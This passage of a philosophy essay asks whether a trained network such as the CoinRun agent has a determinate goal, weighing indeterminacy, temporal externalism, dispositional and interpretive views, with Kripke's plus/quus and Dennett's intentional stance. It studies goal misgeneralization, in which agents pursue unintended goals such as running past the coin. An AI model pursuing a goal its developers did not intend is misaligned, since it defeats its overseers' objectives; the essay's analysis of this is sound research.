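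Bergman argues that the frog's signal is more like "bald". Its possible contents, such as *small dark moving thing*, *fly* and *frog food*, form a short list that ranges from what the frog can detect to what benefits it. The list includes only contents that help explain why the signal was useful in the past, which excludes pellets.

For CoinRun, the same restriction leaves roughly the short list of candidates we already had. It excludes "Touch the coin until training ends, then avoid it", which fits every training episode, because the part about avoiding coins explains none of the rewards.

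Bergman then suggests that an indeterminate state has several contents at once, which explain different things. The content *small dark moving thing* explains what the frog can tell apart, while *frog food* explains why snapping was useful. On this view, theorists who argue about which of these is "the" content disagree only about terminology. Applied to CoinRun, this gives a slightly different result from supervaluation. When the agent reaches the wall without the coin, it has fulfilled one of its state's contents but not another.

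The argument doesn't automatically transfer to goals, because Bergman discusses only states that describe the world and explicitly excludes desires and other motivational states. Defending a theory of content also isn't enough to reassure an engineer. We tolerate the vagueness of "bald" partly because little depends on the borderline cases, and when something does, we can agree on a cut-off. For a trained network, the worrying cases are those in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior, and agreeing to call its goal "the coin" won't make the network stop at the coin.

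### Goals that splinter

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong treats the same problem as an engineering one. He uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features that make up a model of the world break down in a new setting. A goal defined by those features may then no longer have clear implications. In CoinRun, "get to the coin at the end" is a single feature of every training level, but it splits into two when the coin moves. Armstrong calls the task of extending a feature or goal to the new setting *concept extrapolation*.

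Armstrong describes extrapolation as something that can go well or badly, but not as finding an answer that training has already fixed. This fits the indeterminacy view. However, Armstrong is mainly concerned with how a system should extend what people want, and that problem would remain even if every network's goal had determinate content.

As a related safeguard, Shah and colleagues discuss keeping all the functions that did well in training instead of settling on one. For example, a system could use an ensemble of networks and hand the decision to a human when the networks disagree. In a level with a halfway coin, some networks might favour stopping and others running on, so the system would ask a human. Shah and colleagues warn that a system that requires unanimity may be too cautious, while one that averages over the candidates depends heavily on the prior probability it gave each of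 them.

Such an ensemble would be uncertain between several goals rather than having a single indeterminate one. A researcher could inspect each candidate, as with the flight assistant's stored weights. The single CoinRun network has no such list, and it ran past the coin without requesting human input.

### The islanders and the aeroplane

Temporal externalism began as a view about words. Jackman's main example comes from Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). On an isolated island, the only things that fly are birds, and all the birds fly. The islanders have a word, which Jackman gives as "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Nothing they have done or said shows whether the word means *bird* or *flying thing*.

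An islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane for the first time, high in the sky, and calls it an "ave" without hesitation. When he later sees one on the ground, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen a plane on the ground, he would have decided it was not an ave, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that some things besides aves can fly. In both cases, Edwin would think that he had always meant the same thing by "ave" and had held a false belief about aves. Jackman accepts Edwin's judgement in both cases and holds that what Edwin meant before the plane came depends on how his use of the word developed afterwards.

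Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type found in Kenya, and a few years later they named a different-looking type from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't, so whether the statement "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true when someone made it in 1820 depends on the route later explorers took.

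Jackman addresses the argument to people who already accept other forms of externalism. They think that "Thales" refers to a particular man because of a chain of past uses, and that what a speaker means by "contract" depends partly on how the surrounding community uses the word. Both uses belong to a shared practice that extends beyond the moment of speaking. Jackman thinks it would be arbitrary to say that this practice ends with the latest utterance, because that utterance will be part of the next one's past.

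A later development counts only if it leads to a consistent way of using the word that keeps enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs, and no alternative keeps many more of them. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, and its later restriction to female children changed its meaning, because the earlier usage did not leave open whether the word applied to boys.

Jackman argues that later events can make an earlier description true without causing anything in the past, in reply to the many people who suspect that this view requires backward causation. If someone buys a lottery ticket on Monday and it wins on Saturday, they bought the winning ticket on Monday. Jackman calls a word's meaning *settled* at a given moment if it is the same in every possible future that continues from that moment. The meaning of "Grant's zebra" was unsettled in 1820 if exploration could have gone either way, but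 it was determinate given the future that actually followed. If the islanders had died out before any plane arrived, the meaning of "ave" would have been permanently indeterminate.

If only one future was ever possible, then meanings were always settled, and people in 1820 couldn't know how. This puts temporal externalism close to underdetermination. There is an answer about what the CoinRun agent's goal was in March, but it depends partly on what happened in June. Wilson suggested that something like Field's partial denotation fits the islanders' early use of their word, and did not draw Jackman's conclusion.

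### Whether anyone defers to the future

Brown (2000), in *Against Temporal Externalism*, objects that we let experts correct us about what falls under a term, but we don't let future speakers do so. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a good theory of how language changes and predicted that "Grant's zebra" would come to cover many different-looking animals. The naturalists of the day would have expected the term to change its meaning, and would not have worried that their claim about striped feet might be false.

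Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, answers that Brown has picked the wrong kind of change. Some words drift for no good reason, as when the brand name "zipper" became the general word for that kind of fastener. Others change because people learn something, as when they stopped calling whales fish. We have no reason to defer to drift, which is what a linguist's theory would predict. But someone who could see three years ahead and found that biochemists no longer called a certain substance a protein would probably conclude that it isn't one. Jackman says temporal externalism concerns only changes that people make for reasons like these.

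This seems a good answer to Brown's example, but it leaves a gap. In the protein case, we naturally assume that the biochemists discovered something already true of the substance. In the zebra case, discovering that the two types interbreed gave naturalists a reason to make their usage consistent, but they could reasonably have done so in more than one way, and their choice depended on where they had happened to travel first. That choice is what later usage is supposed to contribute to the earlier meaning, and it's the part with the least reason behind it. Jackman grants that the choice may be open before people make it, but holds that the new usage is still an improvement that earlier speakers would have reason to accept.

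### Two copies of a frozen network

To apply temporal externalism to the CoinRun agent, we have to treat its later behaviour as the counterpart of Edwin's later use of "ave". Suppose the engineers freeze the network's weights in March and copy the file. One copy goes to a laboratory that puts coins in random places, where it runs past most of them and reaches the wall. The other goes into a game in which every level has a narrow tunnel halfway along, with a coin filling it. That copy can't get through without touching the coin, and touching the coin ends the episode, so it collects every coin and never reaches the wall.

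If later behaviour settles what a network's goal was earlier, then the first copy's goal in March seems to have been the wall and the second's the coin. But in March there was only one network, and the copies are still identical. They differ only in which levels people gave them, so each would have done just what the other did if they had swapped places.

This is closer to a case Jackman considers than to Twin Earth, where the two speakers already live among different liquids when they say "water". In Jackman's case, a community splits and the two halves develop its language in incompatible ways. Jackman holds that a practice does not survive such a split, so neither half can say what its ancestors meant, and the ancestors' word had no determinate meaning. However, the mere possibility of a split does not make a word's meaning indeterminate.

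By that rule, the network's goal in March was indeterminate because the copies went on to different futures. If the engineers had sent out only the first copy, the goal in March would have been the wall. So whether a network has a determinate goal can depend on whether somebody later copies it. Jackman can accept this, just as some philosophers accept that a person who would otherwise survive would not survive splitting in two. But communities of speakers rarely split neatly in two, while companies routinely run many copies of one network in different surroundings. If this counts as splitting, temporal externalism will often imply, as the indeterminacy view does, that a deployed network had no determinate goal at the end of training.

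Speakers of a language share a practice because they listen to and correct one another. The two copies have no such connection, which undermines the reply that all the copies belong to a single practice, as members of one community do.

A single copy has much the same problem. After seeing a plane land, Edwin gives up a belief and treats his new usage as a continuation of the old. Temporal externalists rely on facts of this sort. Tanesini (2014), in *Temporal externalism*, defines the view in terms of the later linguistic practices of a speaker's community. Haukioja (2019), in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism*, uses "burden-shifting" dispositions to explain what would make the view true. These are roughly a speaker's readiness to let outside facts determine what a word applies to. *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future* (2020) gives a role to speakers' taking back what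 they said earlier. The frozen CoinRun network does not belong to such a community or defer to anyone, and it does not take anything back when it runs past a coin. It cannot treat later behaviour as an authority on what its goal was earlier.

The engineers could agree to describe a network's early goal in light of what it does in the first case that distinguishes the objectives. That would help settle what they mean by "goal", but it's hard to see how it could settle what a state of the network represented.

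The indeterminacy view accounts for the copies more easily in March, when it implies that both have the same open goal, but it has trouble with June. If the first copy's goal is now the wall and the second copy's is still open, then two identical networks differ in their goals only because they have played different levels, although neither has learned anything from them. It seems better to say that both goals are still open. But then the content of a frozen network's goal stays open even after the objectives diverge, unless something other than the test settles it.

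### Why did it go to the wall?

We attribute goals partly to explain behaviour. If someone asks why the agent ran past the coin, "because it was trying to reach the wall" sounds like an explanation. On the indeterminacy view, that answer is neither true nor false. But the agent reliably went to the wall, so something about it must explain why.

Supporters can say that the vehicle explains why the agent pressed "right". What was on the screen set off a pattern of activations, which led the network to press "right" whatever the pattern represents. They can add that goals still explain a lot. During training, "it jumped the obstacle because that helped it get to its goal" is true on both admissible contents. Goals fail to explain behavior only where the two contents favor different actions. Supporters may say that goals should fail there, since someone who knew only that the agent had a goal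 satisfied by both outcomes could not have predicted which way it would go.

Bergman's idea of several contents allows a fuller answer. The content *wall* would explain where the agent went, and *coin* would explain why training kept the state that took it there. But *wall* would explain the agent's path only if the network had responded to the wall in particular. If it only had a habit of pressing "right", *wall* would not explain the behaviour either.

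Temporal externalists face a different difficulty. Jackman says they can explain why Edwin called the plane an ave by saying that he meant *flying thing*. But on their view, he counts as having meant that partly because he went on to call the plane an ave. Similarly, if the agent's goal in March was the wall only because it ran to the wall in June, the goal can't do much to explain the run. Jackman replies that contents that depend on a community's usage raise the same general problem, and that whatever solves it for them should work here too. That may be so, but a community's usage exists before the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas in Edwin's case and the agent's, that behaviour helps settle the content.

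Opponents of both positions will also point out that the network's weights in March already determined how it would act if the coin were placed halfway through the level.

### A system that keeps learning

A frozen network has no way to respond to a distinguishing case by changing. Shah and colleagues describe a system that does. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. It never stops learning, and nobody resets the grid. When $n$ trees are standing, with $n$ below the maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears is

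$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

That comes to about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five, 9% with one and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to chop sustainably, leaving trees alone when few are left.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so any improvement in its chopping brings more reward. Its behaviour at this stage fits both *chop sustainably* and *chop as fast as possible*. Once it chops well enough, the two objectives lead to different behaviour. It then chops even when only one to three trees remain, so most of the 256 grids it runs on lose all their trees, and it gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees standing. By the end of the run that Shah and colleagues show, it chops little until there are at least seven trees, and its grids usually hold between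 six and nine.

In this example, the case that distinguishes the two objectives also changes the agent. Running out of trees gave it its first experience that favoured sustainable chopping over fast chopping. If a goal can start out open and later acquire determinate content, one would expect it to happen this way.

A temporal externalist would say instead that the agent had been after sustainable chopping from the start and was at first bad at it. We often describe learning this way. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things when it has just heard the pop of a pellet gun. If the frog's signal meant only *small dark moving thing*, the frog would now be missing things it used to report correctly, and we would have to say that it had learned something wrong. It is more natural to say that it got better at recognising food. But Bergman acknowledges that the signal's content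 may have changed as the frog learned, which would also fit the frog's improved behaviour.

The agent may have aimed to chop as many trees as possible throughout, and learned that sparing some now leaves more to chop later. On this simpler explanation, its strategy changed but its goal didn't, and we need neither position to describe what happened.

Shah and colleagues also ran versions in which the chance of a new tree on a bare grid was exactly zero, so the trees never came back. This setting makes no difference until the first grid is bare, so two agents with the same starting weights and random seeds, one in each version, would be identical up to that point. The agent whose trees can return later learns to chop sustainably, and the other is left with nothing to chop. A temporal externalist who credits the first with a sustainable goal from the start, because of what it later learns, has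 no such basis for crediting the second. On this view, the two seem to have had different goals while they were still identical, when the only difference was a number in a program that had not yet affected anything. The indeterminacy view gives both agents the same open goal until the first grid is bare, which seems more sensible.

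## The view that the trained network's dispositions settle the content

A frozen network learns nothing from the levels it later plays, so it seems odd to say that playing them could give it a goal. Supporters of the dispositional view conclude that the network already had its goal when training stopped. A thing can have a disposition that it never shows. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent was disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one, so on this view moving the coin only revealed the agent's goal.

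### The argument from fixed weights

The argument has five steps.

1. When training ends, the engineers freeze the network's weights.
2. The weights fix how likely the network is to press each key in response to any possible screen.
3. Together with the rules of the game, these probabilities fix how the agent would tend to behave in any possible level, including distinguishing cases that nobody has built.
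4. What a network's goal is about depends only on facts of this kind, about what it would do. *(An externalist rejects this step.)*
5. So nothing that happens after training can change what the goal is about.

The first three steps are hard to dispute for CoinRun. The network trained on it keeps no memory between screens, so the same screen always produces the same probabilities. An externalist rejects step 4 because the identical networks in the Twin Earth version of CoinRun may have goals about different things.

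Someone can reject step 4 and still accept the conclusion. On the historical view, the network's training history settles the content, rather than its dispositions. That history is also complete when training stops, so deployment adds nothing that could settle the content. Only temporal externalists think later events can settle it.

The conclusion also leaves open whether the goal is determinate. It implies only that if a frozen network's goal isn't determinate at the end of training, it never will be. Supporters still have to show that the network's dispositions favour one content over the others.

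Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Stalnaker's dispositional theory of belief and desire. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even a simple agent trained by reward could have beliefs in this sense.

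Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, so the same behaviour can fit several belief-desire pairs. An agent might run right because it wants to reach the end of the level, or because it wants the coin and believes the coin is there. Dispositionalists can try to separate the two by asking what would change the agent's course. A shopper who wants milk would stop on seeing it, but the CoinRun agent generally doesn't stop for a coin. It is simpler to say that the agent doesn't want the coin than to say that it does but hardly revises its belief that the coin is at the end when it sees the coin somewhere else.

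### Probing the parts of a network

Testing whether a particular glass is fragile risks breaking it, but engineers can test a copy of a frozen network before deployment, as often as they like. The permeable wall was one such test. The agent had never encountered a permeable wall in training, and Langosco and colleagues found that it ran through and kept going all 114 times. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stayed there or come back after passing through.

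Researchers can also test parts of a system separately. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates of future reward for images with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated how much a small change in each pixel would alter the estimate, and the end wall's pixels affected it at least as much as the coin's. So the critic assigns high value to the end wall, even though the actor moves the agent through it.

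If "the network's goal" means whatever the whole system is disposed to bring about, the actor's preference determines the goal. The critic helps train the actor but doesn't choose the key presses, so the engineers could delete it after training and the agent would play exactly as before. An engineer who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

If training resumed, however, the critic's estimates would again affect how the actor changed, so the system's long-run behaviour depends on whether "the system" is the frozen actor or the actor together with the process that trains it. An agent like PlaNet chooses its actions by scoring predicted outcomes, so it would go to the wall if the part that does the scoring gave the wall the highest score. The same estimates can therefore have no effect on behaviour in one design and determine it in another. A dispositionalist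 has to say which system's dispositions count, and may have to accept that two parts of a network have different goals, or that only one of them has a goal.

### Plus and quus

The best-known objections to dispositional theories of meaning come from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains them with a speaker, Jones, who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, Jones answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones had always meant another function, "quus":

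$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In that case, the answer that fits Jones's past meaning is 5. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but asks what fact about Jones made "plus" mean addition. All the sums Jones has done so far fit both functions, much as every training level fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. The dispositionalist answers that Jones was disposed to say 125 all along.

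Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for any human brain, and Jones has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Blackburn replies that a thing can have a disposition even when we can't create the conditions that would trigger it. An ordinary glass would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although we can't get it there. Boghossian objects that the glass could keep its present nature on the journey, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain, Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that he has the potential to be world champion.

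In one way, the view works better for a frozen network than for Jones. The CoinRun screen has a limited number of pixels and colours, so there are finitely many possible screens, and the weights fix a response to each of them. But the content of a goal can cover situations that the network could never receive as input. For example, the goal could be to reach the coin, or to reach it except in games too detailed for the network's input. Both goals would produce the same response to every possible screen.

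Something like quus can also fairly describe what researchers measure in trained networks. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested language models on addition in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. The models were almost always right for numbers no longer than the longest they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Someone who reads meaning directly from dispositions would have to say that such a model does not mean addition by "+".

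Barman and colleagues think that a system with the rule for addition should be able to apply it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually as it runs into limits such as memory. They therefore take a sudden collapse as a sign that the models hadn't acquired the rule. But an eight-digit pocket calculator also fails suddenly, and we still say it adds. We say so because we know how it works and what its makers built it to do, and we couldn't learn either from the way it fails.

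Kripke's second objection is that dispositions can't account for error. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong, but if dispositions fix meaning, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would run into an enemy and die in some levels. If its goal were whatever it is disposed to bring about, its goal in those levels would be to die.

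The third objection is that a disposition concerns what Jones *will* say, while meaning addition has consequences for what Jones *ought* to say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke thought that almost all the objections to dispositional theories came down to this one. Many philosophers deny that meaning involves an "ought" in any strong sense, and accept only that some uses of a word are correct and others incorrect. Similarly, a goal must at least be satisfied by some outcomes and not others. That seems to be enough here, because engineers who say that the agent should have gone to the coin are judging it by their own objective, and the agent need not have an obligation of its own. But the dispositionalist still has to explain what makes some outcomes satisfy the goal and others not, which brings back the problem of error.

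### Idealising the errors away

A natural reply is that only dispositions under good conditions count. Smith would give the right sum if nothing interfered, and the CoinRun agent would reach its goal if it were skilled enough to survive.

Kripke anticipated this reply and thought it led to a dilemma. We could describe the good conditions in purely physical terms, for instance by supposing that Jones's brain had a lot of extra matter. But nobody knows what Jones would say then, and the change might drive Jones mad. Or we could suppose that Jones had whatever it takes to carry out the intention behind "plus". Jones would then give the sum, but only because we have assumed that the intention was to add.

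Improving the CoinRun agent raises the same problem. Engineers could give it a larger network, but they would have to choose values for the extra weights, and different values would produce different behaviour. They could instead imagine the agent with all the skill its goal requires, but they would first have to know the goal. An agent whose goal is the coin may need to recognise coins better, while one whose goal is the end of the level needs to get better at avoiding coins placed halfway through, since touching one ends the episode.

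The usual distinction between capability failures and goal failures is open to the same charge of circularity. When the agent runs past a coin, we can say that it competently pursued the end of the level, or that it was after the coin and failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place, which would be a capability failure. Which description is right depends on the agent's goal, so we can't use the distinction to find out what that goal was. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization, but when they introduce it they say that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" once it has moved.

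Some failures are easy to classify without knowing the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues counted it as a failure of capability when the agent died or got stuck, because it then reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. Setting these cases aside avoids the absurd suggestion that the agent sometimes aims to die, but it doesn't help with the disputed levels, in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end.

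A formal test of goal-directedness can contain the same assumption. Langosco and colleagues try theirs in a small grid, where each square the agent can enter is a possible goal. Their method gives a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position is goal-directed, and the same for a path to its new position. A policy that has merely memorised its moves, and gets stuck when it starts from a different square, scores only about 0.07. To find out which goal a path $\tau$ serves, they compare possible reward functions $R$ by

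$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R).$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function $R$, and $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take path $\tau$. A popular choice makes $P(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that paths become rapidly more probable as their reward increases. Using this formula means assuming that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. An agent that wanted the coin but couldn't recognise it would often take paths that are improbable for a coin-seeker under this formula, so we would tend to infer that it wanted something else.

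Engineers might try to show independently that the agent had the capability. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This shows that a network of that design can learn to go to the coin, but not that the network trained without those levels could already recognise a randomly placed coin and ignored it.

Warren proposes a way to idealise without assuming what the speaker means. In Warren's account, conditions are normal when the speaker is clear-headed, and not drunk or exhausted, for example. Jones means addition if, in such conditions, the proportion of answers other than the sum tends towards zero as Jones answers more questions. For a network, the equivalent conditions might be working hardware and uncorrupted images. The CoinRun agent ran through the permeable wall every time, the kind of regularity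 Warren requires.

Other trained agents behave less regularly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out cases in which the red line was in its way. The remaining 11% could be mistakes by an agent that seeks yellow things. Or the agent's goal may depend partly on shape, or it may have no single goal that covers the new maze. Assuming perfect hardware wouldn't help us choose between these descriptions.

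The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to Warren that someone could mean a function other than addition and reliably give wrong answers for it, and that only an assumption about meaning could rule this out. A dispositionalist can reply that if Jones's reliable responses *make* Jones mean addition, there is no hidden meaning for those responses to conflict with. This reply is consistent, but it makes reliable error impossible, and Smith's forgetting to carry looks like a reliable error.

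A dispositional theory can also avoid heavy idealising by requiring less of the speaker or agent. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* argues that critics have exaggerated how many exceptions dispositional theories face, and that the psychological ones can be handled by a suitably undemanding requirement, which doesn't ask a speaker to give the sum of every pair of numbers. For CoinRun, we might ask only whether the agent would touch a nearby coin with nothing in the way. It often wouldn't, which counts against the coin being its goal without any assumption about how a more skilful agent would play. But this test is undemanding only if the agent can recognise a coin. The agent trained by Shah and colleagues did nearly as well when the coin was invisible, and someone who thinks that it wanted the coin will say that the test was unfair.

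### More natural goals

Another repair uses naturalness as a tie-breaker. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, holds that some contents are more *eligible* than others because they involve more *natural* properties. Things that share a natural property really are alike in some respect, as two spheres are. "Grue" applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, so "green" is the better interpretation of a word whose past use fits both. Lewis gives a similar answer to Kripke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding, which differs from adding for big numbers, is "worse by a disjunction".

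Appealing to naturalness works well against goals that nobody would seriously propose, such as touching the coin until next June and avoiding it after that. Naturalness would exclude such a goal even if the agent's dispositions didn't. Boghossian doubts, however, that any notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that speakers usually know what they mean without working out which interpretation is most natural. This objection matters less for the CoinRun agent, since nobody claims that it knows what its goal is.

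Naturalness doesn't help much in choosing between the coin and the end of the level, since neither goal is a strange patchwork like grue. Lewis also weighs naturalness against how well an interpretation fits the facts. For example, a state that we interpret as an intention to raise a hand should typically cause the hand to go up. For the CoinRun agent, fit already favours moving right over the wall and the coin, so we don't need to argue that a direction is more natural than a kind of object drawn on a screen.

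Lewis also sees that a badly chosen desire can fit the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable belief, because the two errors compensate for each other. A desire for coins and a belief that coins are always at the end of the level are such a pair, if assigning them to the network is a mistake at all. Neither is unnatural, and the belief was true in all 100,000 training levels.

According to Lewis, an interpretation has to fit the roles that an individual's states play in other creatures of the same kind, as well as that individual's own dispositions. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several training runs with different random seeds, so the other members of the CoinRun agent's kind seem to support the same interpretation. If half of them had stopped at the coin, an interpreter would have had to decide whether they belonged to the same kind as the ones that ran past it.

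### Functions without a history

The dispositional view has trouble explaining failure. Functions allow for it, but most theories of function rely on the past, so some philosophers have looked for functions that depend on how a system is now. They want to allow for creatures such as Swampman, an atom-for-atom copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no history, so standard teleosemantics has to deny that his states represent anything. Similarly, a network with randomly chosen weights that happened to match the CoinRun agent's would play just as well, and it seems odd that only the trained network would have a goal.

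Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, discusses two such theories. On Schroeder's theory, a thing's function is to do whatever a regulating process would correct it towards, as the body regulates its temperature. On Nanay's, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Hundertmark argues that both theories rely on dispositions, and that it is often unclear whether a system has a given disposition. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the film only blocks the disposition. A knight in armour, however, isn't vulnerable, although an exact duplicate without the armour would be.

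This leads to a dilemma. If the actual body and surroundings count, as the armour does, then content is too easy to lose. In complete darkness, a visual system can't correct its representations, so on Schroeder's theory they would have no content. Yet people can have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. An animal in an artificial breeding programme might be unable to do anything that would improve its fitness, and on Nanay's theory it would then lack the representations that turn movements into actions.

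The alternative is to set such circumstances aside, like the cling film, and ask what would happen under standard conditions. But the theory has to say which conditions are standard. Hundertmark thinks the plausible answer is those in which everything works as designed, and that design in living things is a matter of past selection, which would make the theory depend on history again.

Neither theory was made for CoinRun. The agent has no fitness, but on a version of Nanay's theory adapted to networks, its function might be to do whatever would increase its reward. In the first laboratory's test levels, this means touching the coin. If someone copied the network onto the second laboratory's machine, its function would immediately become reaching the end, and if someone switched off the reward program, it would have no function at all. One could avoid this by defining the network's standard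 conditions as the levels and rewards it was trained on. This makes its function stable, but only by appealing to its training history.

Hundertmark considers several replies. Supporters could accept that content changes this easily, or find standard conditions that don't depend on history. Hundertmark finds it most promising to base functions on types of thing instead of individuals. For a network, though, the obvious type is "networks trained in this way", which again depends on history.

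A dispositionalist who counts only the network's raw responses to each screen avoids this dilemma, because raw responses need no standard conditions. But without standard conditions, it is hard to say that any response is a mistake. An opponent can also claim that the CoinRun agent *is* disposed to go to coins, and that putting one in an unusual place blocks the disposition, just as the cling film stops the sugar from dissolving. To reject this claim, the dispositionalist needs a reason to treat levels with the coin placed halfway through as a fair test.

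### What identical networks share

A compromise is to let dispositions settle one kind of content and outside facts settle another. Two systems that are alike inside have the same *narrow content*, whereas *wide content* also depends on their history or surroundings. In an example of Lewis's, Fred and Ted have each heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine. Their states play the same roles in their thinking and behaviour, but the two towns are on opposite sides of the world. Only Fred believes that Castlemaine, Victoria, is pretty, but their beliefs have the same content in what Lewis calls the narrowly psychological sense.

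By analogy, the identical networks in the two CoinRun laboratories have the same narrow goal, whatever it is, but may still have different wide goals, one about coins and the other about the end of the level. An engineer who wants to predict what either network will do in a new level needs to know only the narrow goal. We would need to know the wide goal to say that the first network made a mistake when it ran past a coin. The externalist and the dispositionalist could then both be right, since they would be talking about different kinds of content.

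Supporters of the historical view may reply that narrow content isn't really the content of a goal, because it leaves out what would satisfy the goal. Narrow content is certainly hard to put into words. "Water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth, and "coin" may be no better for describing what the two networks have in common. Lewis suggests describing such contents from the subject's point of view, as properties it takes itself to have or wants to have. Moving right is easy to describe this way, as getting further to the right than one is now. But narrow content has to come from the same dispositions, so Kripke's objections still apply. Someone who knew how the network would respond to every screen could still ask whether its goal was to move right or to get something else by moving right.

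## The view that a goal is whatever best interprets the behaviour

On the interpretive view, the CoinRun network's goal is whichever goal makes the best sense of how it would respond to every possible screen. If someone knew all those responses and identified that goal, no further fact about the network's internals or its past could show they were wrong.

### The intentional stance

This view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what serves those wants. For example,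 a good chess player can predict many of a computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board, while nobody could play against it by tracing its circuits.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps us guess how bears will behave as the climate changes, whether or not they actually have such a belief.

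Dennett treated goals as more than useful fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them could be shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A list of everything the CoinRun agent does in a thousand levels would be enormous, but "it is trying to get to the right-hand end" captures much of it in a few words. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but it has a definite location and helps explain why the chair tips over. His position was more moderate than the one Xu and Rivera (2024) describe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, where they summarise the intentional stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

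A pattern can be real even if it has exceptions, so an interpreter can treat some actions as mistakes. When the agent runs into an enemy and dies, we don't have to say that it wanted to die, because "it wants to reach the end but is sometimes clumsy" fits its other movements much better. Defenders of the interpretive view therefore have an answer to Kripke's objection about error, which is a serious problem for simple dispositional theories.

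Shah and colleagues cite the intentional stance as the inspiration for their definition of a goal that is consistent with behaviour, so they require only that someone could view the behaviour as performing a task well. Their definition is weaker than Dennett's view, though, because every goal that fits the behaviour counts, not just the one that fits best.

In one example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When they gave it $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer, but Gopher may just have been copying the form of the samples.

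Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, raised this kind of doubt about the known examples of goal misgeneralization in an interview quoted in Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), saying that a system might be "just following the wrong heuristic". Hadshar finds that the examples so far conclusively show only *behavioural* goal misgeneralization, but suggests that the distinction between this and the "actual" kind may be misplaced. Someone who holds the interpretive view would agree with that suggestion. On that view, Gopher wants to ask a question first if treating it as wanting this is the best way to predict its answers.

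### Before anyone moves the coin

Assuming that the CoinRun agent wants the coin yields the same predictions in training as assuming that it wants to reach the end wall. If only behaviour in training counts, the agent's goal is indeterminate between the two. Dennett was willing to accept such indeterminacy. In "Real Patterns", he allowed that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact about which of them was right.

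The tie may disappear if wider behaviour counts, such as whatever the agent actually goes on to do. In that case, its runs past the coin in June would help determine its goal in March, and the view would face the same problem that temporal externalism faces when engineers send identical copies of a network into different games.

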